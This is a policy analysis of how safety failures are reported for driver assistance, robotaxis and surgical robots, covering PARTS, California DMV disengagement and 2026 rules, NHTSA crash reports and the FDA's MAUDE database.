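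PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, but those with serious or fatal injuries by only 41.8%. The first figure is higher because nearly 90% of the crashes it covers involved only injuries that police classed as suspected minor, and those crashes fell by 57%. NHTSA quotes the 55% on its PARTS page but omits the 42%, which matters more for preventing deaths.

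In the mileage study, carmakers had collected readings in different ways, some when owners visited a dealer and some over a wireless link, and only 44% of the relevant crashed vehicles had usable mileage. But estimates made between two readings were generally accurate to within 500 miles, even when the nearest reading was two years away. An annual total for each vehicle may therefore be enough for this kind of analysis, without revealing where anyone drove. Operators of driverless fleets could supply the missing denominator just as easily.

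### Where the systems may fall short

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) is the closest the partnership has come to studying failures. It analyzes cars that crashed in ways driver assistance features should help prevent, to find the conditions under which an unusually large share of them had the relevant feature.

Of the cars that ran into another vehicle on dry roads, 20.6% had automatic braking, compared with 30.5% on ice or frost. Among cars hit from behind, the share was about the same in both conditions, 38.2% on dry roads and 36.0% on ice, so the difference doesn't seem to arise just because more of the cars on icy roads have the feature. A rough calculation from these shares, using the same odds ratio as before and not adjusting for drivers or model years, gives a reduction of 58% on dry roads and 22% on ice. Still, a weaker effect on ice is plausible, since braking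 depends on grip.

The finding about teenagers is harder to explain. Cars that injured pedestrians or cyclists aged 15 to 19 had pedestrian braking in 29.3% of cases, compared with 24.0% for victims aged 20 to 64. PARTS doesn't know why, but suggests that teenagers may take more risks and give the sensors less time to detect them. It also couldn't compare these crashes with cars hit from behind, because those crashes involve no pedestrian.

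PARTS has no sensor logs, which could show whether the car detected the teenager and when it began to brake. It can alert carmakers to a possible weakness, and their engineers can then search their own records for the cause, but PARTS doesn't share what they find. If one firm discovers that its camera loses track of people on scooters, for example, its competitors may have to discover the same fault themselves.

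The data also leave out near misses. If a car stops just short of a cyclist, there is no police report and so nothing for PARTS to analyse. Results are slow to arrive as well. The August 2026 study used crashes only up to September 2023, whereas NASA can issue an alert after a single pilot's report. A three-year delay is tolerable for measuring whether a technology works, but far too long for a warning about a software fault.

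PARTS may become more useful for finding faults. MITRE, its steward, said in *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) that future studies would try to establish whether a feature was on during a crash. Carmakers are also exploring wider use of data that cars transmit while driving. But any member could veto a proposal to share detailed failure records.

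### Who is missing

NHTSA's list of members includes Tesla and Volkswagen but not BMW or Mercedes-Benz. The main study and its three follow-ups, on mileage, injuries and driving conditions, all used data from the same nine carmakers, which did not include Tesla or Volkswagen. Nissan contributed to the 2022 study but not to these four. The membership list therefore overstates how much of the market a given result covers, although the nine carmakers accounted for more than 80% of US sales in 2024.

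Waymo and Zoox are absent as well. NHTSA currently admits only vehicle manufacturers, which seems to exclude Waymo because it puts its software in cars that other companies build. Tesla runs robotaxis, but as of June 2025 the PARTS data included no automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions.

If PARTS admitted robotaxi firms, it would also have to change its method. PARTS compares cars with a feature to similar cars without it, but a driverless fleet has no such comparison group, so analysts would need mileage and a benchmark for human drivers. The three-carmaker rule would also block results for any city with only one or two fleets. Robotaxi firms must already report crashes to NHTSA, so a steward would add most by collecting what those reports lack, especially mileage and near misses.

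## California's disengagement reports and what replaced them

Robotaxi firms don't belong to PARTS, but those testing in California have had to report two things that PARTS lacks. From 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated cars, required every company testing them on public roads to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how many disengagements they had, meaning occasions when the technology needed help. Journalists and campaigners used the figures to rank the companies. In April 2026 the DMV, which no longer considered these reports the best measure of safety, replaced them with narrower ones.

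### What counted as a disengagement

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reproduces the old legal definition of a disengagement. With a test driver aboard, it was a switch out of automated mode because a failure of the technology was detected or because safety required the driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, it was any deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

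For each event, companies had to state who or what had initiated it: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. They also had to give each car's automated miles month by month, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. An entry might have looked like this (the event is invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 11 March 2025 |
| Driver present | Yes |
| Initiated by | Test driver |
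| Location | Street |
| Cause | Car began a left turn without giving way to an oncoming cyclist |

This is a near miss, and another developer could at least test its own software on the same kind of turn. But the entry doesn't give the car's speed or its distance from the cyclist, so nobody outside the company could judge how close they came to colliding.

### Miles per disengagement

The last reports covered December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog published the totals for several firms in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Dividing miles by disengagements gives the usual score:

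| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

On this measure, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, scored more than three times as high as Waymo. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Zoox had only 20 events, but the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles, well above Waymo's score. Even so, Zoox's higher score may not mean that its cars are safer.

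The figures also seem to cover only cars with a test driver. Waymo, Zoox and Nuro account for 4.7 million miles, and the Assembly's briefing reports another 4.2 million miles of driverless testing. Together these make up nearly all of the state's total.

### Why the ranking misleads

Companies had to decide for themselves when safety "required" a takeover. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called the disengagement statistic messy because different teams reported different things. One firm might report every takeover near a pedestrian, while another might replay the event in simulation, conclude that the car would have stopped anyway, and leave the takeover out of its report.

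Companies also scored worse when their test drivers were cautious. Suppose two companies use identical software, and each drives 100,000 miles and meets 20 awkward situations, two of which would end in a crash if nobody intervened. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, so it reports 20 disengagements and scores 5,000 miles per disengagement. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash is imminent, so it reports two and scores 50,000, although it is taking the greater risk.

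Routes affect the disengagement rate almost as much. Software that averages one disengagement every 50,000 miles on freeways and one every 5,000 miles downtown would average about 26,000 miles per disengagement overall if freeways made up 90% of its mileage, but only about 5,500 if they made up 10%.

The largest omission was commercial service, where companies with a deployment permit did not have to report disengagements. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the Assembly's briefing. All companies together reported only about 23 million test miles in the three years to November 2025, so most of Waymo's driving must have fallen outside the reports.

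Waymo's miles per disengagement tracked its progress poorly. Robohub put the figure for 2018 at about 11,000, up from 5,600 the year before. For the year to November 2020 it was 29,945, just ahead of Cruise's 28,520, and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) called the two companies the leaders. By 2025 Waymo's figure had fallen by about a third, to 19,234, even though the company was by then providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The figure probably fell because Waymo's most reliable driving had moved into commercial service, leaving harder or newer work in the test fleet.

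The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### What companies said, and the case for keeping the reports

Companies had complained about disengagement reports for years, and Claims Journal (2020) reported that they questioned the value of the data. When the DMV proposed to expand the reporting in 2025, the industry collectively opposed it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* summarises the industry's argument that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, so a disengagement need not indicate a failure, and that other measures are more closely linked to safety. The DMV accepted this argument and dropped the reports.

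The companies had an obvious interest in ending a public ranking, but their criticism was sound. Still, outsiders could use disengagement rates to decide what to ask companies, even though the rates weren't a sound way to rank them. Claims Journal noted that, despite their faults, the rates were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Consumer Watchdog used the last reports to criticise Nuro, whose technology Uber planned to use in robotaxis. Nuro drove 646 miles per disengagement, down from 2,044 the year before, while Zoox's figure was 94 times as high as Nuro's. Nuro may have had a good explanation, such as a new vehicle or harder routes, but a drop of two-thirds within one company was a fair reason to ask for one.

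The written causes were valuable too, since a competitor could learn from them without knowing how the reporting company scored. The DMV could have kept the entries and stopped publishing anything that could be used to rank companies, or it could have tightened the definition of a disengagement and applied it to commercial fleets. One of its new measures does tighten the definition, but it leaves out some of the most instructive events.

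### The rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, as it announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They introduce four regular measures:

- **Vehicle immobilisation:** a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely.
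- **System failure:** a malfunction prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Companies report it when the person in the driver's seat takes over because of it.
- **Miles travelled:** the distance each vehicle drives in automated mode.
- **Hard braking:** the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (m/s), with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a posted limit of 35 mph or more.

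In 2021, a diagnostic check in a Pony.ai test car misread a tiny rounding error as a fault in the car's location. The automated system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. If a test driver had taken over in time, the new rules would count this as a reportable failure.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the reporting duties for test fleets, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets those for vehicles in public use. The duty to report hard braking is the only one that applies just to testing.

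| Measure | Test vehicles | Deployed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisations | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, if able to operate without a driver |
| System failures | Monthly, if a test driver is aboard | Quarterly, if a person must be ready to take over |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular reports |

The duties for test fleets begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which is 26 August 2026 counting from 28 April. For deployed fleets, the first reports cover the first full calendar quarter, July to September 2026. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

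Companies must also send the DMV their federal crash reports for California. Analysts could combine these with the new mileage figures to calculate a crash rate for every commercial fleet in the state.

The new system may not last. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, reports that the Teamsters union has promised to sue and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules. It adds that the reporting duties overlap with federal ones.

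### One braking event

Suppose a test car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) on a road with a 40 mph limit. A van moving at 10 m/s pulls into its lane 8 metres ahead. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, so without braking the car would hit the van in 1.6 seconds. The system brakes at a steady 6 m/s² for 0.8 seconds.

The speed drop is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 m/s, which is above the 3 m/s threshold. The deceleration is above 5 m/s² and lasts longer than half a second, and the speed limit is above 35 mph, so the company must report the event. By the end of the braking, the car is doing 10.2 m/s, almost the same speed as the van, and the gap between them has shrunk by only about 2 of its 8 metres.

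The company would record the time and place, the type of object (another vehicle), the 8-metre gap, the closing speed of 5 m/s, the speed drop and the highest braking rate. That is much more precise than a disengagement entry. An analyst can divide the gap by the closing speed to find how long the car had before a collision, and compare that time across companies. Companies can also record that the system recognised no object, which would help analysts find cars that brake when nothing is there.

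Small changes would make the same event unreportable. If the car braked at 5.5 m/s² for half a second, it would lose only 2.75 m/s, which is too little to report. At 4.9 m/s², it could brake to a stop without passing the deceleration threshold. On a street with a 25 mph limit, even the hardest braking would not be reportable.

The DMV chose these limits after companies commented on an earlier draft. It worried that reports of harmless or even commendable braking would mislead the public, and it reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. The Assembly's briefing supports the concern about rear-end collisions, citing a study that put 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 in that category.

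But the speed cutoff excludes many of the near misses that matter most to pedestrians. If a child steps out from behind a parked van on a residential street and the car stops half a metre short, the company usually doesn't have to report it, because California's default speed limit on such streets is 25 mph.

### What the public can see

The DMV published the disengagement reports every year. The testing rules require each company to supply a second version of the new data with confidential business information removed, and to justify each removal. The public may be able to obtain that version under California's public-records law, but the confidentiality section does not commit the DMV to publishing it routinely.

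How much people can learn will therefore depend on what companies remove and how closely the DMV checks their reasons. A company might argue that the exact locations of its test cars reveal where it plans to launch next. The rules separately protect private owners by letting a manufacturer whose automated cars belong to private individuals leave out the time, place and identification number when it reports an immobilisation or system failure.

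### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo cars across the city stopped at dark traffic lights and in traffic lanes. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With so many signals out at once, remote staff could easily have fallen behind with the requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks.

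The Assembly's briefing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Axios put the whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the figure must count stops, some of them by the same car. SFCTA also found that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times and that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

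Under the old rules, Waymo would not have had to report any of these stops as disengagements, because the cars were in commercial service. The DMV had learned of earlier blockages only from social media and the news. Under the new rules, the 63 retrievals would count as immobilisations, and Waymo would have to say how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. It would also have to report whether several of its cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other.

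That is a clear improvement, but 63 is only 4% of 1,593. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off by itself does not meet the definition, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. The reporting form leaves some doubt about this, because its list of ways to clear a car from the lane includes a command from a remote assistant, who advises the car without driving it. If companies follow the definition, though, the official record of a similar power cut would leave out most of the disruption.

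The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told state regulators that city records did not give a comprehensive view of how the cars had affected the emergency response. The agency relied partly on data that Waymo had shared about the stops.

### Are the new measures harder to game?

Mileage is easy to audit, and bystanders can see when a robotaxi needs a tow. Cars log hard braking, and software can check the logs against fixed thresholds, so nobody has to judge whether an event was serious. A company could avoid reporting hard braking by programming its cars to brake at just under 5 m/s², but if that caused a crash, it would have to report the crash instead, which would be much worse for the company.

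Companies have more control over whether an immobilisation must be reported. A company that promptly sends a driver to restart a car has to report it, but one that waits 20 minutes for remote staff to do so does not, which could discourage the quicker response. Counting every stop of two minutes or more in a traffic lane would remove that incentive, and would have included all 1,593 stops in the power cut.

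System failures are still the easiest events to leave out of the reports. In the invented left turn, the test driver had to intervene to protect a cyclist, so the old definition clearly covered the event. Under the new definition, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and the software made a bad decision. The DMV could reply that failures include "degraded" performance, but two companies could still reach different conclusions in good faith. The rules do close one loophole by requiring a company to report a failure even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

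The DMV can also ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure, and it can suspend a deployment permit if a company submits misleading data. These powers make outright lying risky. But because the DMV both collects the reports and decides on permits, companies have a reason to interpret doubtful cases in their own favour. For example, a company applying to test without a driver must submit a year's record of failures and hard braking. Aviation avoided this conflict by sending pilots' reports to NASA, which cannot take away a licence.

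### Can one company learn from another?

The common format should help, because every company must use the same units and give locations to four decimal places, which is accurate to about 11 metres. If the DMV releases those locations, Zoox could see where other companies' test cars brake hard and check its own logs for the same junctions. Monthly reports would also bring such warnings much sooner than the old reports, in which an event from December 2024 did not appear until February 2026.

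Coverage of causes is weaker. System-failure reports must explain the cause in plain language, but the fields for an immobilisation don't include one. The DMV originally wanted companies applying for permits to explain what led to each hard-braking event and what they had done about it. It dropped the requirement because someone would have had to review each event by hand. Dropping it saved companies work but removed the part of the record that other developers could have learned the most from.

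The power cut showed that a safeguard designed for cars that are occasionally unsure can be overloaded when every car needs it at once, which is useful for any operator whose cars depend on remote staff to know. This became public because Waymo explained within days how its cars handle dark traffic signals and, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported, said it would improve the software. A list of 63 immobilisations would have shown competitors where cars got stuck, but not why.

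The new measures can also miss a dangerous pattern. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", a legal term meaning that severe injury is substantially likely before the DMV can finish investigating. A deployed car that drives through a construction zone without stopping or hitting anything adds only miles to the quarterly figures. A police officer could issue a notice, but only if one was there to see it.

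To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV data showing how it has fixed the problem. Other robotaxi firms will also encounter construction zones and would benefit from knowing what Waymo's software got wrong, but the procedure involves only Waymo and the DMV.

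## Federal crash reports for automated cars in the United States

The main nationwide public record of automated-car failures is the set of crash reports that NHTSA has required since June 2021 under its Standing General Order. Before then, some manufacturers had to report deaths and injuries to the agency, but only quarterly and only when someone had alleged a defect. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, those reports did not identify which vehicles had automation.

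NHTSA issued its Standing General Order under its existing power to demand information about possible defects, so it did not have to write a regulation first. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves, so private drivers don't have to report anything. It went to 108 companies at first, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 are on the list now. They include carmakers such as Ford, robotaxi developers, and suppliers such as Nvidia.

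### Which crashes count

The order separates automated driving systems from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed at the same time while a person supervises. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. Automatic emergency braking, the main feature that PARTS studies, is not Level 2 on its own.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Suppose a Level 2 system hands control back to the driver ten seconds before the car hits a parked lorry, and the car's airbags go off. The company must report the crash even though the driver was steering at impact. NHTSA chose 30 seconds because people need time to take over and may be confused about whether they or the car is driving.

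A car can also be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and the van behind swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi's operator may have to report the crash.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Someone taken to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
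| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Airbag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can be an unverified complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. Failing to report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

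### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, removed the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. Companies had complained that the deadline meant keeping staff on call every weekend, and NHTSA admitted that it often didn't follow up for several days. The amendment also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only trigger, most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies, and monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. It kept the 30-second rule, the broad definition of a crash and the coverage of driver assistance.

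Operators also no longer have to report a collision in which another vehicle bumps an automated car and the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less. NHTSA says that minor collisions seldom give it anything to act on. That is probably true of any single bump, but a series of light rear-end collisions could reveal that a car brakes for no reason.

Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information like this. NHTSA last received approval in March 2023, for three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA sought three more years with the current rules unchanged, after rejecting almost every change that commenters proposed. The order itself runs until April 2028, but companies don't have to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number.

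NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, but as of May 2026 it had not published a proposal. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes a separate planned regulation, which would test how automated cars behave on the road. The entry for those tests in the Office of Management and Budget's online regulatory agenda mentions measures to track safety outcomes, so the tests could eventually create a reason to collect mileage too.

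### One report, before and after

In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi hit a fence in Austin, Texas. NHTSA publishes reports of such crashes in a monthly spreadsheet, and the entry for this one shows which details of a crash are public and which are not.

| Field | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Company and vehicle | Tesla, 2026 Model Y |
| Vehicle identification number | NHTSA withholds the last six characters |
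| Date | July 2025; NHTSA withholds the day |
| City | Austin |
| System in use | Automated driving |
| Software version | The company may ask to withhold it |
| Within the conditions the system was designed for? | The company may ask to withhold it |
| Narrative | Tesla withheld it until May 2026 |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* summarises the narrative. The safety monitor in the car asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, and drove the car over the kerb and into a metal fence. Without the narrative, the entry looked like a failure of the driving software, even though a person was driving. Another Tesla robotaxi crashed under remote control in January 2026. Any company that lets remote staff drive its cars could learn from these two crashes, but the redacted entries leave out the details it would need.

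### What companies may hide

A company can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its design conditions, and the narrative. It must bracket the words in the narrative that it wants to hide and send NHTSA a letter justifying the claim. NHTSA tells companies to keep their claims narrow, but according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it keeps the material confidential until its chief counsel rules on a properly filed request. A company that brackets its whole narrative can therefore keep it secret at least until then.

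Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narratives in all its robotaxi reports. In March 2026, Electrek (2026) contrasted Tesla with Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, which gave full descriptions of their crashes. Two months later, Tesla refiled its 17 robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claim, Electrek reported. The narratives mostly described minor crashes. In a list that EVWire compiled, the average speed was 5.9 mph, and in several cases another road user had hit a stationary Tesla. While Tesla withheld the narratives, nobody outside the company and NHTSA could distinguish these minor crashes from serious software failures.

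Tesla has not made the same change for driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla files about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and hides the narrative in 99.9% of those reports. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none. The public therefore cannot read an account of what happened in most reported Level 2 crashes.

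Despite the redactions, Lambert's team can often identify the crash a report describes by converting the reported time to local time and comparing the city, vehicle and outcome with local news stories. The public can therefore sometimes learn who died, but still not what the car did. A pool needs to share what the car did without revealing who died.

### The insurance institute's study of Waymo

The full narratives made possible *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind IIHS's finding that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less often than human drivers. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. They removed hundreds of redundant records, then excluded a quarter of the rest because the car was in manual mode, was not on a public road, or had not actually crashed.

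That left 736 crashes. The researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They assumed so if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. By this standard, only 22% of the crashes were comparable with those in police records.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, based on about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was about 68% lower, with a 95% range of roughly 60% to 76% that reflects only the role of chance in a count of 64 crashes.

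The comparison also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to dismiss. Waymo would have had about 203 crashes at the human rate, so the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 140 of Waymo's crashes. That is nearly a quarter of the crashes they dismissed across all companies. Disagreement over borderline cases could shrink the difference but probably not erase it. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because human drivers fail to report many crashes that they should.

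Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. Waymo's own comparison of injury crashes shows a similar pattern, with 96% fewer collisions at intersections but only 44% fewer front-to-rear collisions. A rival could reasonably conclude that it should study how other drivers react when its own cars brake.

Researchers may not be able to repeat this work for long. NHTSA expects about 5,425 automated-driving crash reports a year, more than three times the number of records the study drew from three and a half years of reports. Teoh and colleagues say their method of reading narratives is unsustainable. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for a single up-to-date record of each crash, standard codes for crash type and damage, monthly mileage by location, and a ban on redacting whole narratives.

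### Better data links mean more reports

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators monitor their cars closely, but private owners drive most Level 2 cars, and some of those cars send the manufacturer little or no data after a crash. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 airbag crashes with driver assistance on. One receives automatic alerts and learns of 95, while the other relies on complaints from owners and learns of 20. The first will look almost five times as dangerous, although both had the same number of crashes. Tesla's 85% share may partly reflect better data links, and its drivers probably also use driver assistance for more miles than any other carmaker's drivers.

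The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) considers the notice rule a significant weakness because a company can avoid having to report crashes by not collecting data on them. Its main example is Ford. The NTSB found that Ford used data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not designed the system to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when NTSB investigators contacted it after a month. Consumer Reports wants to require any company that is technically able to monitor its cars to find and report their crashes.

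NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, not just a car's data link. That doesn't answer the objection, since a company that receives no notice of a crash still has nothing to report. Under the Consumer Reports proposal, companies would no longer benefit from not looking for crashes, although there would still be a gap for older cars without a data link.

NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and consumer complaints. It declined to require independent verification of each report because that would delay the reports. This is a sensible choice for an early warning system, but it lets errors into the public data. Some companies have filed Level 2 crashes as automated driving crashes, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them on corrections.

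### No mileage, no near misses

NHTSA also refused to collect mileage. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for finding defects, but it leaves the public with crash counts instead of crash rates per mile, and California already collects mileage.

The reports leave out near misses because the order covers only events with a physical impact. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal. If a car passes a stopped bus and no child is in the way, there is no crash, so the company doesn't have to report it. NHTSA can still learn of such events from complaints or the press. It decided not to require near-miss reports because of the extra work for companies.

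### The industry's objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the car industry, says that NHTSA's estimate of the reporting work leaves out the time carmakers must spend examining crashes that turn out not to be reportable. The agency estimates two hours for each report, or 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million a year in total. Between 2018 and 2022, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year under older rules, and the number of cars with Level 2 systems is growing quickly.

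The objection is fair, but the costs are small. At NHTSA's average labour cost of about $126 an hour, spending one hour on each of 18,000 notices would add $2.3 million, bringing the total to about 30 cents for each new vehicle sold in the United States. At ten hours per notice, the total would be about $1.60 per vehicle.

The Alliance wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports, exempt minor damage, and shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, as in European rules. The shorter window would exclude crashes like the earlier example, in which a car hands back control ten seconds before hitting a lorry. Dropping Level 2 would remove reports that NHTSA says have informed numerous investigations. The Alliance has a stronger case against duplicate reporting. It would support a national database if states and cities could not impose separate reporting duties, and a single format would help analysts as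 well as companies. It also complains that the data are of limited use without mileage, but its recommended changes do not include collecting mileage data.

### What a rival engineer can learn

The order works well for a regulator. Companies cannot opt out, robotaxi firms are included, and NHTSA can demand whatever else it needs after a worrying report, whereas a competing company can see only the published spreadsheet.

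An engineer at another company can build a rough simulation of a crash from a full narrative, and a hundred narratives can reveal situations that nobody thought to test. But even a complete description of a crash may not explain why the software acted as it did, and the public data contain no sensor logs. A rival may learn, for instance, that a robotaxi hit a parked trailer, but not whether the car failed to detect the trailer or misjudged its width.

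The order does not require companies to report what they fixed, either. If NHTSA or the company identifies a safety defect, the public recall records can supply some of this information, but many faults that engineers would like to know about never lead to a recall. The order also has no equivalent of NASA's alerts. Such an alert could have warned other robotaxi operators about remote driving soon after the fence crash in Austin, but the public explanation came ten months later, when Tesla chose to release it.

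## Surgical robots and AI medical devices: the American device-report database

Robotaxi firms don't have to report near misses to NHTSA, but makers of medical devices must report many of theirs to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each year the FDA receives more than two million reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. It publishes them in a database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which anyone can search, including rival manufacturers.

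### Malfunctions that hurt nobody

Suppose a surgical robot's arm twitches without a command while the surgeon is stitching near an artery. The instrument misses the artery and the patient is unharmed. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* explains that once the manufacturer learns of the twitch, it must file a report if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The law therefore requires manufacturers to report some near misses. It also covers some hazards found earlier, such as a crack that a nurse finds in an instrument before the operation.

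| Who must report | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could kill or seriously injure next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer |
| Hospital, clinic or nursing home | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty |

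Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily. The weak point is malfunctions seen in hospitals (bottom right of the table). Hospital staff see most malfunctions, but the hospital does not have to report them, and the manufacturer has to report them only once it finds out.

Unlike aviation's confidential reports, which protect everyone involved, a public MAUDE entry names the manufacturer and the product. It usually includes an account of the event and the manufacturer's own assessment. The FDA removes trade secrets, private details about patients, and the identity of both the reporter and the hospital. Filing a report is not legally an admission that the device caused the harm, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. On the same page, the FDA warns against using the database to compare rates between devices, because many events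 go unreported and nobody records how often each device is used.

### Fourteen years of surgical robots

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues collected all 10,624 MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They wrote software to extract details from the written accounts, using dictionaries of injuries and instruments, and rules for recognising negation so that "no injury" would not count as an injury. They then checked the results by hand.

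The reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Another 160 reports described an injury although the reporter had filed them as a malfunction or "other". The main kinds of failure differed in how often they hurt someone. (Some reports belong in more than one row.)

| Failure | Reports | Reports with injury or death | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 120 | 8% |
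| Electrical arcing, charring or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 17% |
| Instrument moved or switched on or off by itself | 1,078 | 54 | 5% |
| System error | 536 | 24 | 4% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 7% |

Arcing and unintended movement were about equally common, but arcing was more than three times as likely to injure the patient. A manufacturer that ranked its problems by the number of malfunctions would have missed that difference. System errors seldom caused a reported injury, but in 62% of cases the surgeons had to stop using the robot and finish the operation by another method.

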